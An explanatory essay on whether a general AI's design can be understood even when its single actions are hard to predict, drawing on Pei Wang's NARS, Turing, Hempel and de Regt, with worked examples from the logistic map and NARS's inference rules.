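# Whether a general AI's inner working can be understood when its behaviour is hard to predict or explain

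## The claim and the background needed to judge it

Researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI) aim to build a computer system that can learn to deal with problems in any field, rather than one that only carries out the task its programmers had in mind. They have no agreed definition of AGI, and they disagree about whether people could understand such a system once it was built. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University in Philadelphia, has worked on his own general-purpose system since the early 1990s. He thinks people will understand how a general AI works, because they will have needed that understanding to build it, but will still often fail to predict what it does next. Other writers expect general AI to outgrow human comprehension altogether.

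Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018) support the first half of this view in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, where they write that the behaviour of an AGI will remain "understandable and predictable in principle". But they later say that accurately predicting how Wang's system NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, a program that reasons from beliefs it can revise) will process a task requires knowing more than its design.

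These two statements are consistent only if "in principle" is a major qualification. The authors remark that, for an omniscient observer, all the system's decisions would follow from the relevant factors taken together. So "predictable in principle" seems to mean predictable by someone who has the design, the complete history of the system and unlimited time to calculate, which no engineer has. On this reading, the claim is a strong one about understanding the system but a fairly weak one about forecasting its behaviour. The authors also deny only that intelligent machines will become "completely incomprehensible, unpredictable, and uncontrollable", which still allows for machines that are quite hard to understand, predict and control.

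### The singularity, and the opposite complaint

The "singularity" in the paper's title is the idea of a moment after which humans can no longer understand intelligent machines. Wang, Liu and Dougherty break this idea into three claims. The first is that a single number can measure a system's intelligence. The second is that an AI can raise its own number by learning or by improving itself. The third is that once the number passes the human level, the machine's whole future is beyond our comprehension and looks to us like a single point.

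They accept that a machine's score on solving problems might rise without limit, far above any human's, but they dispute that the mechanism behind the score must change as it rises. They argue that as long as the designers' specification of that mechanism still holds, people know how the system works, however good it gets. They have seen no convincing evidence for a machine whose capability and rate of learning both grow exponentially, and they doubt that there is a long series of ever better thinking mechanisms beyond the human one. But they concede that if such a machine existed, it would reach a point beyond which people could not understand how it works. Their claim therefore depends on there being no such machine, and the support for that is an absence of evidence, which is weaker than an argument that runaway growth cannot happen.

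The paper also replied to a 2017 article by Braga and Logan, who held that AGI is impossible, partly because computers only carry out what their programmers ask of them. Wang and his co-authors stress how much the designers leave open when they answer this article, but how much the designers know when they argue against the singularity.

### Programs that learn

Suppose a programmer writes an email filter that moves any message containing one of forty listed words to the junk folder. Anyone who reads the list can say what will happen to any message, today or in ten years. Now suppose she writes a filter that starts with no list and decides by counting how often the owner has thrown away messages containing each word. The instructions for counting are just as short and readable. Yet two people who install it will have different filters after a year, and the programmer cannot say what either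 one will do with a given message until she looks at the counts.

The counting procedure is the filter's *design*, meaning what its builders specify. In a larger system, the design includes the architecture, the rules for learning or inference, and the method of allocating time and memory. The messages and the owner's reactions to them are the filter's *experience*. The table of counts is its *learned content*, meaning whatever experience has left in the system. Wang, Liu and Dougherty make nearly the same distinction. They call a system's general knowledge and procedures, which are mostly built in, its "intelligence", and what it acquires through experience its "beliefs and skills". They admit that the exact boundary depends on how a particular system is built.

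The first filter performs what computer scientists call computation, which means it follows a predetermined procedure that turns an input into an output and gives the same result every time. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) lists the situations in which this approach fails: the problem can't be clearly defined as a mapping from inputs to outputs, no procedure for solving it is known, or the known procedure takes more time or memory than the system has. People face such situations most of the time and manage reasonably well, and Wang considers this ability to be intelligence. His working definition is the capacity to adapt to the environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources.

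A system of this sort does not repeat itself exactly. If a user gives NARS the same problem twice, the first attempt has already changed its memory, and nobody resets it in between. NARS may return the earlier answer, or it may find a different one because other work in the meantime has made different beliefs accessible. Wang and his co-authors say the processing usually becomes stable on familiar problems.

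### Neural networks and language models

The second email filter is simple enough that its owner could open the table and read it. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, the learned content is much harder to read. A network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function:

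y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output y then serves as an input to units in the next layer. A large network has billions of weights, and no programmer chooses their values. Training typically starts from random ones. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired output (this error is the loss, L), and works out for every weight which direction of change would make the loss smaller. It then moves each weight w a little in that direction,

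w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size, and goes on to further examples. The designers choose the arrangement of the units, the loss, the updating rule and the data. The weights come out at the other end. Every step is ordinary calculus, and knowing all of it tells one almost nothing about what weight number 4,000,000 is for.

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next, and training raises the probability of the one that actually did. To write, the program picks a word or part of a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers, human judgements of its answers and tasks whose results a program can check, so that it follows instructions and carries out longer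 jobs. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. A conversation still counts as experience because it shapes the replies, but it doesn't change the weights unless the developers train on it.

Wang did not regard these systems as the general AI his claim describes. In 2018 he and his co-authors expected that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, would not lead to AGI. A year later he complained that such methods have trouble learning in real time, as data arrives piece by piece. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026, Wang (2007) still insists that AGI and language models are not the same thing. A defender could therefore protect the claim by setting aside whatever researchers find out about language models. The claim would then lose much of its interest, because language models are the most general learning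 systems in wide use, and most people who ask whether we can understand AI are asking about them.

### The argument in five premises

Wang does not number the steps of his argument, but it divides fairly naturally into five:

1. The builders of a general AI understand its design.
2. The design stays fixed as the system's capability grows.
3. What the system does depends on its design, its experience and the resources available to it, all together.
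4. Speed, memory and unfamiliar experience therefore make its single actions hard to foresee.
5. People can steer the system by shaping its experience.

Wang treats premise 1, that the builders understand the design, as partly a matter of definition. He prefers to define intelligence by the principles a system follows rather than by the problems it can solve. On that definition, anyone who achieves AI has understood the principles well enough to program them, and the machine stays comprehensible because it keeps following them, even where it outperforms us. He says a machine that ran on principles beyond human understanding would be better called an artificial god. This definition settles very little about a working machine that someone finds by trial and error. Wang, Liu and Dougherty consider trying many designs and keeping the best, but they call this usually unrealistic because of the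 computing resources it takes and the risks it brings. Their judgement is a practical forecast and could be wrong.

NARS is Wang's model example of a fixed design (premise 2). Its grammar, inference rules and control routines are mostly built in and independent of experience, apart from some adjustable parameters. He and his co-authors allow that a system might learn at this level too, but they compare such learning to the evolution of a species, which is slow and in which a bad change is usually fatal. They are also unimpressed by programs that rewrite their own source code, since languages such as Lisp and Prolog have long permitted it, and a programmer can get the same effect in any other language by changing stored data. This last point also seems to weaken their case, because if changing data can do whatever changing code can do, unchanged code doesn't guarantee that the system still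 thinks in the way its designers specified.

Premise 3, that behaviour has several sources, is the least controversial of the five, and Wang has held it for a long time. In a dialogue that Muehlhauser (2012), then head of a non-profit institute for AGI safety, published, Wang said that an AGI's behaviour would depend on its body, its initial motivation and its individual experience as well as on its built-in principles. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* has a compact notation for this. Let P = ⟨p₀, …, pₜ⟩ be everything the system has perceived up to time t, and A = ⟨a₀, …, aₜ⟩ everything it has done. Then

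A = F(P)

where F is the principle the system follows. Someone can understand F perfectly and have no idea what A will be, for lack of P. The notation leaves resources implicit, but they matter too: with a tighter deadline, the same system with the same history may have to settle for a different answer.

Wang attributes the difficulty of foreseeing single actions (premise 4) to how the machine works. Each machine has its own history, and each task changes its memory irreversibly. Because time is short, it can use only some of its beliefs on a problem, and which ones it uses depends on what else it has been doing. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* does discuss speed and storage, but as limits on the system. One could also argue that a machine is hard to predict because it takes more steps, or holds more facts, than a human observer can follow, but that is a different argument and needs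 its own support.

The case for steering (premise 5) starts with the design of NARS, which contains no particular goal. All its original goals come from the designer or the user, so whoever supplies its experience has a great deal of influence. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, Wang sums up a 2015 paper he co-wrote by saying that education is the most important way to make AGI safe. But NARS also derives new goals from old ones, and a derived goal can become stronger than the goal it came from and even suppress it. Wang told Muehlhauser that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that works with insufficient knowledge and resources, so "steer" here has to mean influence.

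### Turing's learning machine

Braga and Logan's complaint that computers only do as they are told goes back to Ada Lovelace. In 1842 she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" and had no pretensions to originate anything. The mathematician Alan Turing took up her objection in the paper that proposed the imitation game (Turing, 1950) and gave two replies that bear on Wang's argument.

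In one reply that does not involve learning, Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect, or had done it hastily. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were prone to assume that a mind which grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Since that is false, a person can know a program completely and still not know what it will do. Of everything in these texts, this comes closest to the argument from the observer's limited speed, and it applies to Wang's designers too. Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to work out from its answers how it would respond to a number not yet tried. The example shows that even a small, fixed program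 can baffle an observer who sees only its answers. It does not address Wang's claim, which is about people who know the design.

The other reply is the learning machine. Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped the child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. The teacher would give instructions in some language as well as rewards and punishments, which carry too little information on their own. Turing saw that this looks paradoxical, because a machine's rules ought to describe its reactions whatever happens to it, and so cannot change. He answered that the rules that change are lesser ones, valid only temporarily, and drew a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He and Wang agree that a fixed design underlies the changing learned content.

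Turing and Wang differ on how people would arrive at the design. Turing expected to find a good child machine by experiment, teaching one, seeing how well it learned and then trying another. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, though he thought the experimenter could speed it up by tracing the causes of a weakness. Even so, someone could succeed this way while understanding the result much less than Wang requires.

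Turing and Wang differ even more sharply on what people would know about the machine afterwards. Turing wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He added that this should apply most strongly to the later education of a machine whose original design was well tested. Wang holds nearly the opposite view, that people would understand how the machine works but find its particular actions hard to predict.

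Turing and Wang conflict less than they seem to, partly because they mean different things by the inside of a machine. Turing was contrasting his teacher with a programmer doing ordinary calculations, who wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher lacks that picture, and so doesn't know the machine's current state or what it has learned. Wang claims to understand the machine's design, so both could be right about the same machine. They also disagree less about prediction than they seem to, since Wang and his co-authors expect stable processing on familiar problems and Turing promised only partial success. They still disagree about where confidence in such a machine should come from. Wang relies on the theory behind its design, while Turing's teacher has to rely mostly on how the machine has responded so far. The developers of a language model seem closer to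 Turing's teacher, since they know the training procedure in full but can't simply read what the model has learned from its weights.

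## Understanding, explaining, predicting and controlling are different things

Neither Turing's view of the learning machine nor Wang's makes sense unless understanding and predicting can come apart. People who argue about AI also bring in explaining and controlling, often without noticing the switch. Four definitions help to keep them separate:

- A person *understands* a system if she has a roughly correct account of how it works, and can use it to see how the system tends to behave, and what would change that, without calculating every step.
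- A person *explains* an event if she says why it happened, citing particular facts and general principles that together gave reason to expect it.
- A person *predicts* something if she states it, on some ground, before she knows whether it is so. A single-case prediction is about one occasion. An aggregate prediction is about an average, a rate or a tendency over many occasions.
- A person *controls* a system to the extent that she can bring its behaviour to a result she has chosen, and keep it there, by acting on it.

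In this report, as in Douglas's *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, whether a claim is a prediction depends on what the forecaster knows, not on when the event happens. A geologist who says which fossils will turn up in a certain layer is predicting, although the animals died long ago.

An astronomer can understand, explain and predict a solar eclipse, and can do nothing whatever about it. Other combinations need more argument.

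### Understanding

A theory can explain the tides even if nobody in the room can follow it. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) points out that explanation relates a theory to a phenomenon, while understanding also needs a person who understands. Calling an AI understandable is therefore incomplete without saying who can understand it. Wang mostly means the builders and others who have learned the theory behind the design, which would leave out most users.

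Understanding requires a person who understands, but that doesn't make it only a feeling. Scientists have often felt they understood something when their explanations turned out to be wrong, and *Understanding Physics* (2021) uses this history to argue that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Understanding can also be tested without relying on the feeling, as the philosopher Michael Scriven remarked in 1962 that examiners routinely do.

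The philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test of this kind. Under it, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences" of it "without performing exact calculations". The wording is de Regt's, as given in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*.

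Someone who thinks of the air in a sealed can as moving molecules can see, without calculating anything, that heating the can raises the pressure. Heat speeds up the molecules, and faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can use the gas law to calculate the right pressure, but could not have said beforehand whether it would rise or fall, fails this test of understanding.

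De Regt offers this as one sufficient condition and allows that there may be others. He counts a phenomenon as understood if it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. The reviewer objects that just-so stories seem to meet these conditions. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) goes further and denies that truth is the crucial condition, partly because scientists learn much from idealised and even fictional models. *Understanding Physics*, by contrast, requires explanations that are at least approximately correct.

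The stricter requirement seems better for judging claims about AI, because a false picture of a machine can be easy to use and lead to correct expectations for years before it fails. Wang can meet this requirement easily, since the builders wrote the design and can hardly be wrong about its main principles. It is much harder to meet for anyone who offers a neat account of what a machine has learned.

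### Explaining and predicting

The philosopher John Dewey once noticed that when he took glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate, soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped and then went back in. He explained that he had trapped cool air under the glasses. The hot glass warmed the air, which expanded and pushed the soap film outwards, and when everything cooled the air shrank again.

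For Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, this is an argument with a definite form:

C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ (particular facts, such as the temperature of the suds)

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ (general laws, such as those relating the temperature and volume of a gas)

therefore E (the bubbles grow and then recede)

Hempel allows laws that make E merely probable, but he requires at least one general law. If Dewey had made the same argument before he lifted the glasses out of the water, he would have been predicting the bubbles. Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had concluded in 1948 that explanation and prediction share one logical structure and differ only in what the speaker already knows, which philosophers call the symmetry thesis.

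The thesis claims that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel came to defend only the first claim firmly. Koplik spots, which are small whitish spots inside the cheeks, are an early sign of measles, so a doctor who sees them can predict the fever, but the spots don't explain it. Douglas makes the same point with a falling barometer, which is good evidence that rain is coming but a "lousy explanation" of it.

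Critics also attacked the half that Hempel defended. Scriven argued in 1959 that the aim of evolutionary biology is explanation, not prediction. Hempel quotes Stephen Toulmin's version of this point, that no scientist has ever used Darwin's theory to predict the arrival of a new species, yet many competent scientists think the theory explains a great deal.

Hempel answered by separating the story of evolution from the theory of mutation and natural selection. The story describes dinosaurs appearing and later dying out, but doesn't explain why. To explain why they died out, a biologist has to add many hypotheses about their bodies, surroundings and competitors. If those hypotheses are specific enough to make extinction probable, anyone who had known them in time could have predicted it with the same probability. Otherwise, biologists have explained less than they think.

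This reply is consistent, but it relies heavily on "anyone who had known them in time". Another of Scriven's examples is a collapsed bridge. Investigators rule out an excessive load and external damage, find signs of metal fatigue and conclude that fatigue caused the collapse. They know the fatigue was severe enough only because the bridge fell. Hempel calls such an explanation *self-evidencing*, meaning that the event is an indispensable part of the evidence for what explains it. He denies that this is circular, since the investigators are not trying to prove that the bridge fell. He also thinks his thesis still holds, because someone might have found a way to measure the fatigue beforehand.

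So Scriven is right about what people can do in practice, and Hempel may still be right about what they could have done with more information. Wang and his co-authors seem to use "predictable in principle" about AI in Hempel's conditional sense, meaning that someone who knew enough beforehand could have predicted the behaviour. Many explanations of a learning machine will probably also be self-evidencing, in that the behaviour being explained is part of the evidence for the explanation. For example, after the machine gives a strange answer, an engineer may work out which belief it must have relied on, partly from the answer itself.

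Hempel's standard also rules out some explanations that cite only a necessary condition. Scriven had suggested that a doctor can explain a patient's paresis, a paralysis that only syphilis causes, by citing the earlier syphilis, although few people with syphilis ever develop it. Hempel replied that one might as well explain a man's winning the Irish sweepstakes by his having bought a ticket. The same objection applies to explaining a machine's remark by finding similar text in its training data. The remark may have depended on that text, but the machine was also trained on a great deal of other text and did not repeat most of it.

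Hempel points out that even astronomers cannot forecast where the planets will be from physical laws and the planets' present positions alone. They must also assume that nothing will interfere in the meantime, such as an unexpected comet hitting Mars. That is usually a safe assumption about planets. For a machine that learns, the corresponding assumption has to cover everything people will tell it and everything else it will come across between now and the date being forecast.

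### A rule that fits on one line

One might still suspect that forecasts fail only because the systems are complicated and the forecasters lack the details. The *logistic map* is a good answer to this. Start with any number between 0 and 1 and apply the following rule again and again:

x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n))

Starting from 0.30, the rule gives 0.840, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321 and 0.872. Starting from 0.31, it gives 0.034 at the seventh step instead of 0.872. The difference has grown from 0.01 to about 0.84, which is most of the range.

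The reason becomes clear if one writes x as sin²φ, for some angle φ. Then

4 sin²φ (1 − sin²φ) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ)

so each step simply doubles the angle, and doubles any error in it. The error in x itself grows faster at some steps than at others, but it also doubles per step on average. An error of one part in ten billion therefore swamps the forecast once 2ⁿ reaches about 10¹⁰, which happens after about 33 steps. Measuring the starting number ten times more accurately buys only three or so more.

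This is a different obstacle from computational irreducibility, where nobody can reach the result faster than by running every step. Here there is a formula that jumps straight to step n:

x(n) = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x(0))

The formula is exact. It is no help to anyone who doesn't have the starting number to enough digits.

People who know the rule nevertheless know a lot about the map. They can see without calculation that values near the middle go almost to 1, that values near 1 drop almost to 0, and that values near 0 then climb, roughly quadrupling at each step until they are no longer small. This is the kind of insight that de Regt's test asks for. They can also say exactly how the values spread out in the long run. For almost every starting number, repeated doubling distributes the angles evenly, and from this it follows that

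share of the time that x lies below c = (2/π) arcsin √c

For c = 0.25 the square root is 1/2, whose arcsine is π/6, so the share is one third. By symmetry x also spends a third of its time above 0.75, which leaves a third for the middle half of the range. Some starting numbers are exceptions, such as 0.75, which the rule maps to itself, but the probability of picking one at random is zero. Aggregate prediction is therefore as good as it can be, even though single-case prediction fails after a few dozen steps.

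The system can also be controlled. Near 0.75, the rule turns a small deviation d into about −2d. Suppose someone can look at x after every step and move it by up to 0.01. She can wait until x comes within 0.005 of 0.75, which happens about once in 136 steps, then move it to 0.75 and cancel each new deviation while it is still tiny. She has to forecast at most one step ahead, but she needs to see the system clearly and be able to act before the error has grown.

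### Predicting and controlling without understanding

In Galileo's *Two New Sciences*, a character called Sagredo has learned from gunners that a cannon shoots furthest with its barrel raised to 45 degrees. The gunners knew from practice how raising or lowering the barrel would change the shot, and to that extent could control where it fell, without knowing why the rule held. Hempel uses the story to show what Galileo's laws of motion added. The laws explained the gunners' rule, and they also implied something that perhaps nobody had observed, that shots fired the same number of degrees above and below 45 travel equally far. Galileo's understanding therefore carried over to shots beyond those the gunners had learned to predict from practice.

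Animal training is a more everyday case. A child can teach a dog to sit by holding a biscuit above its head, giving it the biscuit when it sits, and repeating this with the word "sit" until the dog responds to the word alone. She needs no theory of learning or knowledge of the dog's brain. She does rely on a rough prediction that the dog will more often do what has earned it a biscuit, but on a particular occasion it may do something else, for example if it sees a squirrel. Turing wanted to educate his child machine partly by reward and punishment, so the machine's teacher would be in much the same position as the child training the dog.

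With computers, prediction can be perfect even when there is almost no understanding. Creel notes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that someone who has a network's weights and a new image can, at least for a smaller network, work out the classification in advance by following the response of every unit. An engineer can get the same result by running a copy. It may still be unclear why the network classifies the image as it does, or how much any one unit contributed.

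### Which kind of understanding Wang claims

David Marr, who studied vision, thought there were three levels at which people could understand anything that processes information: the problem it solves, the method it uses and the physical means of performing that method. For a shop till, the problem is adding up prices. A shop wants addition because the total should not depend on the order in which the cashier scans the goods. The method might be to add the digits column by column and carry, and gears or transistors might perform it. Someone may know a great deal at one level and very little at another, since the same method of addition can run on gears, on transistors or on paper.

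Creel partly builds on Marr in distinguishing three kinds of *transparency*, her word for what a skilled person can know about a complex program:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or step-by-step method, the program carries out. Climate modellers often lose it as they patch their programs with fixes that work but have no basis in theory.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the written code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists once put the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results, and discovered coding errors that nobody in their field had known about.
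- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one particular run, with its actual data and hardware. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a telescope hanging from a balloon, and nobody could discover that by reading the code.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. She also thinks programs are opaque because of their size and complexity, not their speed. Even a trivial calculation happens too fast to follow, but anyone can inspect it afterwards.

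Creel adds in a footnote that programs that learn have at least two algorithms to know about, the one that guides the learning and the one the program has learned. This is close to the distinction between design and learned content.

In these terms, Wang claims that people will understand both the problem a general AI solves, which is adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources, and the method it uses to learn and reason. Creel would call this functional transparency of the built-in algorithm. The builders will normally have a fair amount of structural transparency too, since they write the code, though the cosmologists also thought they had it for their code. Wang does not claim that people will understand the skills and beliefs the system acquires, or what happened on a particular run.

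That leaves out what many people want to know. Someone whose loan application the system has rejected wants to know which of its beliefs counted against her, where it got them, and whether it would have decided differently with more time. She can learn from the design only that these questions have answers. The engineers might find the answers in the system's records, but they would learn them by reading the records, not by understanding the design.

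In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll makes a stronger claim than Wang. He argues that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design and purpose and through its inputs and outputs, and can always examine and explain its mechanisms. The part about design and purpose is close to Wang's view. The part about mechanisms seems too optimistic, unless examining a mechanism already counts as understanding it, because an engineer can examine every step of Creel's network and still not understand it. Marr himself allowed for problems that many processes solve together, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If some of what a machine learns is like that, nobody will find a shorter account of it.

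### Is understanding empty if it yields no forecasts?

One objection is that people who can't predict what a machine will do don't understand it, however much they know about its design. Some philosophers partly support this objection. De Regt, in *Kelvin’s dictum revived*, counts someone as understanding a system if she can forecast its behaviour using a theory or model. Douglas thinks scientists should distrust any explanation that generates no new predictions, because predictions are a check on the imagination. Walters, in *Prediction and the Goal of Understanding*, examines the link between prediction and understanding through theories on which the mind constantly predicts its own input. These theories face the "dark room problem", in which a creature that wanted only to avoid surprise would do best to sit in a dark room where nothing happens. It would predict its input very well there,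 but it seems unlikely to understand much.

Wang's defenders can accept that understanding must yield some predictions, and reply that knowing a design lets us predict general tendencies. De Regt's own criterion asks for qualitative consequences and explicitly does not require exact calculation. The logistic map shows that predictions of tendencies can be precise and could be shown wrong. If x spent half its time below 0.25, the mathematics would be refuted. The design of NARS also supports predictions, though much looser ones. Two copies with different histories should come to disagree, a tighter deadline should often produce a less considered answer, and answers to familiar problems should usually stabilise.

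The map is an imperfect guide to learning systems, though. Its rule alone determines its long-run behaviour because almost every starting point leads to the same distribution. A learning system is supposed to keep the effects of its history, so its tendencies depend on its experience as well as its design. Someone who knows only the design can say a fair amount about how the system will change but rather little about what it will end up doing. Parents are in a similar position when they know only that children copy what gets them attention.

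The other weakness is vagueness. In *Prediction and explanation in historical natural science*, Cleland observes that scientists who study particular past events often accept a hypothesis without any successful prediction, and that the predictions they do make are typically too vague for success or failure to matter much. Historical scientists seem to manage this way, which counts in favour of explanation without prediction. But someone deciding whether to put a machine in charge of a hospital pharmacy needs to know how often it will make a dangerous mistake, and knowing that it "usually settles down" doesn't give her that rate. The objection therefore shows that Wang's kind of understanding is more useful when somebody can put a rate on the tendencies, which takes measurement as well as theory. It doesn't show that understanding is always empty without single-case prediction.

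| Case | Understanding | Explanation | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomer and a solar eclipse | Yes | Yes | Single eclipses, very accurately | None |
| Mathematician and the logistic map | Yes | Yes, from earlier values | Single values for a few dozen steps; long-run shares exactly | Yes, with a small correction at each step |
| Biologist and the origin of a species | Of the general mechanism | Partial, and after the event | Hardly any single cases | Very little in the wild |
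| Doctor who sees Koplik spots | Not from the spots | No | Usually reliable | None from the spots |
| Gunners before Galileo | No | No | Good for familiar shots | Yes, over the range |
| Child training a dog | Very little | Very little | Rough tendencies | Partial |
| Engineer running a copy of a neural network | Of the design only | Not from the copy | Exact, for the same input and state | Not from the copy |
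| Builder of NARS, on Wang's account | Of the design | Often only after the event | Mostly tendencies | Influence through experience |

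## A reasoning system with known rules and unforeseen answers

Wang and his colleagues have published the rules of NARS in enough detail that a reader can follow some of its inferences with a pocket calculator.

These rules all follow from the condition in Wang's definition of intelligence, insufficient knowledge and resources. Wang, Li and Hammer (2018), in *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, break this condition down into three demands on the program:

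- It is finite. Its processor speed and storage stay the same however much it has to do.
- It works in real time. A new problem may arrive at any moment, and a solution may lose its value while somebody waits for it.
- It is open. It accepts input about anything at all, provided the input is in a format it can read.

So the program can't rely on a ready-made procedure for every problem, and it has neither the time to consult everything it has stored nor the space to keep it all. Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, adds that this shortage continues after NARS finds a solution, since more evidence or processing time may still change the solution. An engineer who has seen NARS answer a question therefore can't be sure it will give the same answer again.

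### Beliefs and the evidence for them

NARS stores its beliefs as sentences in a formal language called Narsese. The simplest kind of sentence links two terms, as in "robin → bird", which means that a robin is a kind of bird. Each belief carries two numbers that summarise the evidence for it. If the system has met w relevant cases, and w⁺ of them counted in favour, then

frequency: f = w⁺ / w

confidence: c = w / (w + k)

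where k is a constant, usually 1. Frequency is the share of the evidence in favour. Confidence measures how much evidence there is, by comparing the present amount with what the system would have after k more cases. One favourable case gives f = 1 and c = 0.5, while ninety-nine favourable cases give f = 1 and c = 0.99. No finite amount of evidence brings the confidence up to 1, so every belief remains open to revision. This is why Wang calls the system non-axiomatic.

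Neither number measures whether a belief is true of the world. A copy of NARS whose only evidence about birds came from penguins and ostriches could follow all its rules and still assign high confidence to the belief that birds don't fly.

The program often needs a single number in order to compare two answers. For this, Wang, Hammer and colleagues (2020), in *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0*, use the *expectation*, an estimate of how often the statement will hold in future:

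e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5

With no evidence, e is 0.5. Substituting the definitions of f and c gives e = (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k), so the system in effect starts with k imaginary cases, half of them in favour.

The value of k can determine which answer the system chooses. Wang's lecture notes *Inference Rules* compare a record of n successes out of n with a record of 19 out of 20. With k = 1, the perfect record is preferred once n is more than 6. With k = 10, n must be more than 15. Wang calls k a personality parameter, and two systems with identical experience can disagree because their builders set it differently.

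### Two systems that share a design

The rule for deduction joins two beliefs that have a term in common. From "M → P" with truth value (f₁, c₁) and "S → M" with truth value (f₂, c₂), NARS derives "S → P" with

f = f₁f₂

c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

Suppose systems A and B are copies of the same program, with k = 1. A has records of ten birds, nine of which flew. B has records of four, one of which flew. A user has told both systems that robins are birds, and they have stored this with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, the default values for a statement a user types in. The user then asks both whether robins fly.

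| System | "Birds fly" (f, c) | "Robins fly" (f, c) | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.74 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.25, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.18 | 0.46 |
| B with A's evidence added | 0.71, 0.93 | 0.71, 0.60 | 0.63 |

For A, the confidence of the conclusion is 0.9 × 1 × 0.91 × 0.9, or about 0.74, and the expectation is 0.74 × 0.4 + 0.5, or about 0.79. The same steps give B an expectation of 0.46, which is close to no opinion rather than a belief that robins can't fly. The deduction rule multiplies the frequencies into the confidence, so a generalisation that mostly fails gives little confidence in any conclusion about robins. If none of B's birds had flown, the confidence would have been zero, and B would have had no usable conclusion. Anyone who knows the rule can see this without calculating, as de Regt's test requires.

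If the user now gives B the evidence from A's ten birds, NARS's *revision* rule pools it with the evidence B already has. B then has ten favourable cases out of fourteen, and its expectation that robins fly rises to 0.63. The user has changed B's answer without changing its code. A stays at 0.79 until it receives the evidence from B's four birds, after which the two agree. The rules explain all three answers, but nobody could have worked out any of them from the rules alone.

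The example makes prediction look easier than it is, though. The reader knows everything the two systems have experienced and which two beliefs they will use, and can therefore forecast their answers exactly. In an actual run, the reader would also have to predict which beliefs the program will use, and the rules of inference don't determine that.

### The working cycle

NARS files its beliefs and tasks under *concepts*, one for each term. A task may be new information to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. The concept for "robin" gives access to the beliefs and tasks that mention robins. Every concept, task and belief has a *priority*, a number that determines its share of the system's attention. As *Self in NARS* and Wang's lecture notes *Memory and Control* both describe it, the program then repeats one short cycle for as long as it runs:

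1. It selects a concept, such as "robin".
2. It selects a task from that concept, such as the question whether robins fly.
3. It selects a belief from the same concept, such as the belief that robins are birds.
4. It applies whichever inference rules fit the pair. Here they produce a new question, whether birds fly, because an answer to that would help with the original question.
5. It adjusts the priorities of the concept, the task and the belief, and puts them back.
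6. It files the new task under the concepts it mentions, and reports an answer to the user if it has found a better one than before.

Even the question about robins therefore takes several cycles. One cycle produces the question about birds, and later ones must find the belief that birds fly and combine it with the belief that robins are birds. Between these steps, the program may work on other things for any number of cycles.

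The program selects items probabilistically in the first three steps. In the 2020 design, the chance of selecting an item is roughly proportional to its priority. If the program always took the item with the highest priority, that item might keep the others waiting indefinitely, because a task in NARS is hardly ever finished. An item with low priority needs an occasional turn, or it could never prove useful. When a container is full, the program deletes the item with the lowest priority to make room.

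Each item's priority decays at its own rate, and rises again when a belief proves useful or a related task arrives. A question also loses priority as its answer improves. In the 2020 design, the program multiplies the priority of a yes-or-no question by one minus the confidence of the best answer so far. If A's question about robins started with a priority of 0.80, the answer with confidence 0.74 would cut it to about 0.21. The question would stay in memory but get far fewer turns.

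NARS's behaviour also depends on the state of the whole system. It keeps a running score, called *satisfaction*, of how far events match its goals, and uses it to help decide what gets attention. It also gives concepts a measure of liking or dislike, based on past satisfaction. Wang, Li and Hammer let the program act on less confident beliefs when these values are extreme, so that it can respond quickly to something like danger. The same belief could therefore lead to action at one moment but not at another.

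### Why a repeated question can take a different path

Suppose A also believes that robins have wings, again with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and has observed ten other winged things, six of which flew. If it reasons from its belief that robins are birds, its expectation that they fly is 0.79, as before. If it reasons from its belief that they have wings, the expectation is only 0.55. If it has time to do both, it pools the evidence and the expectation is 0.76.

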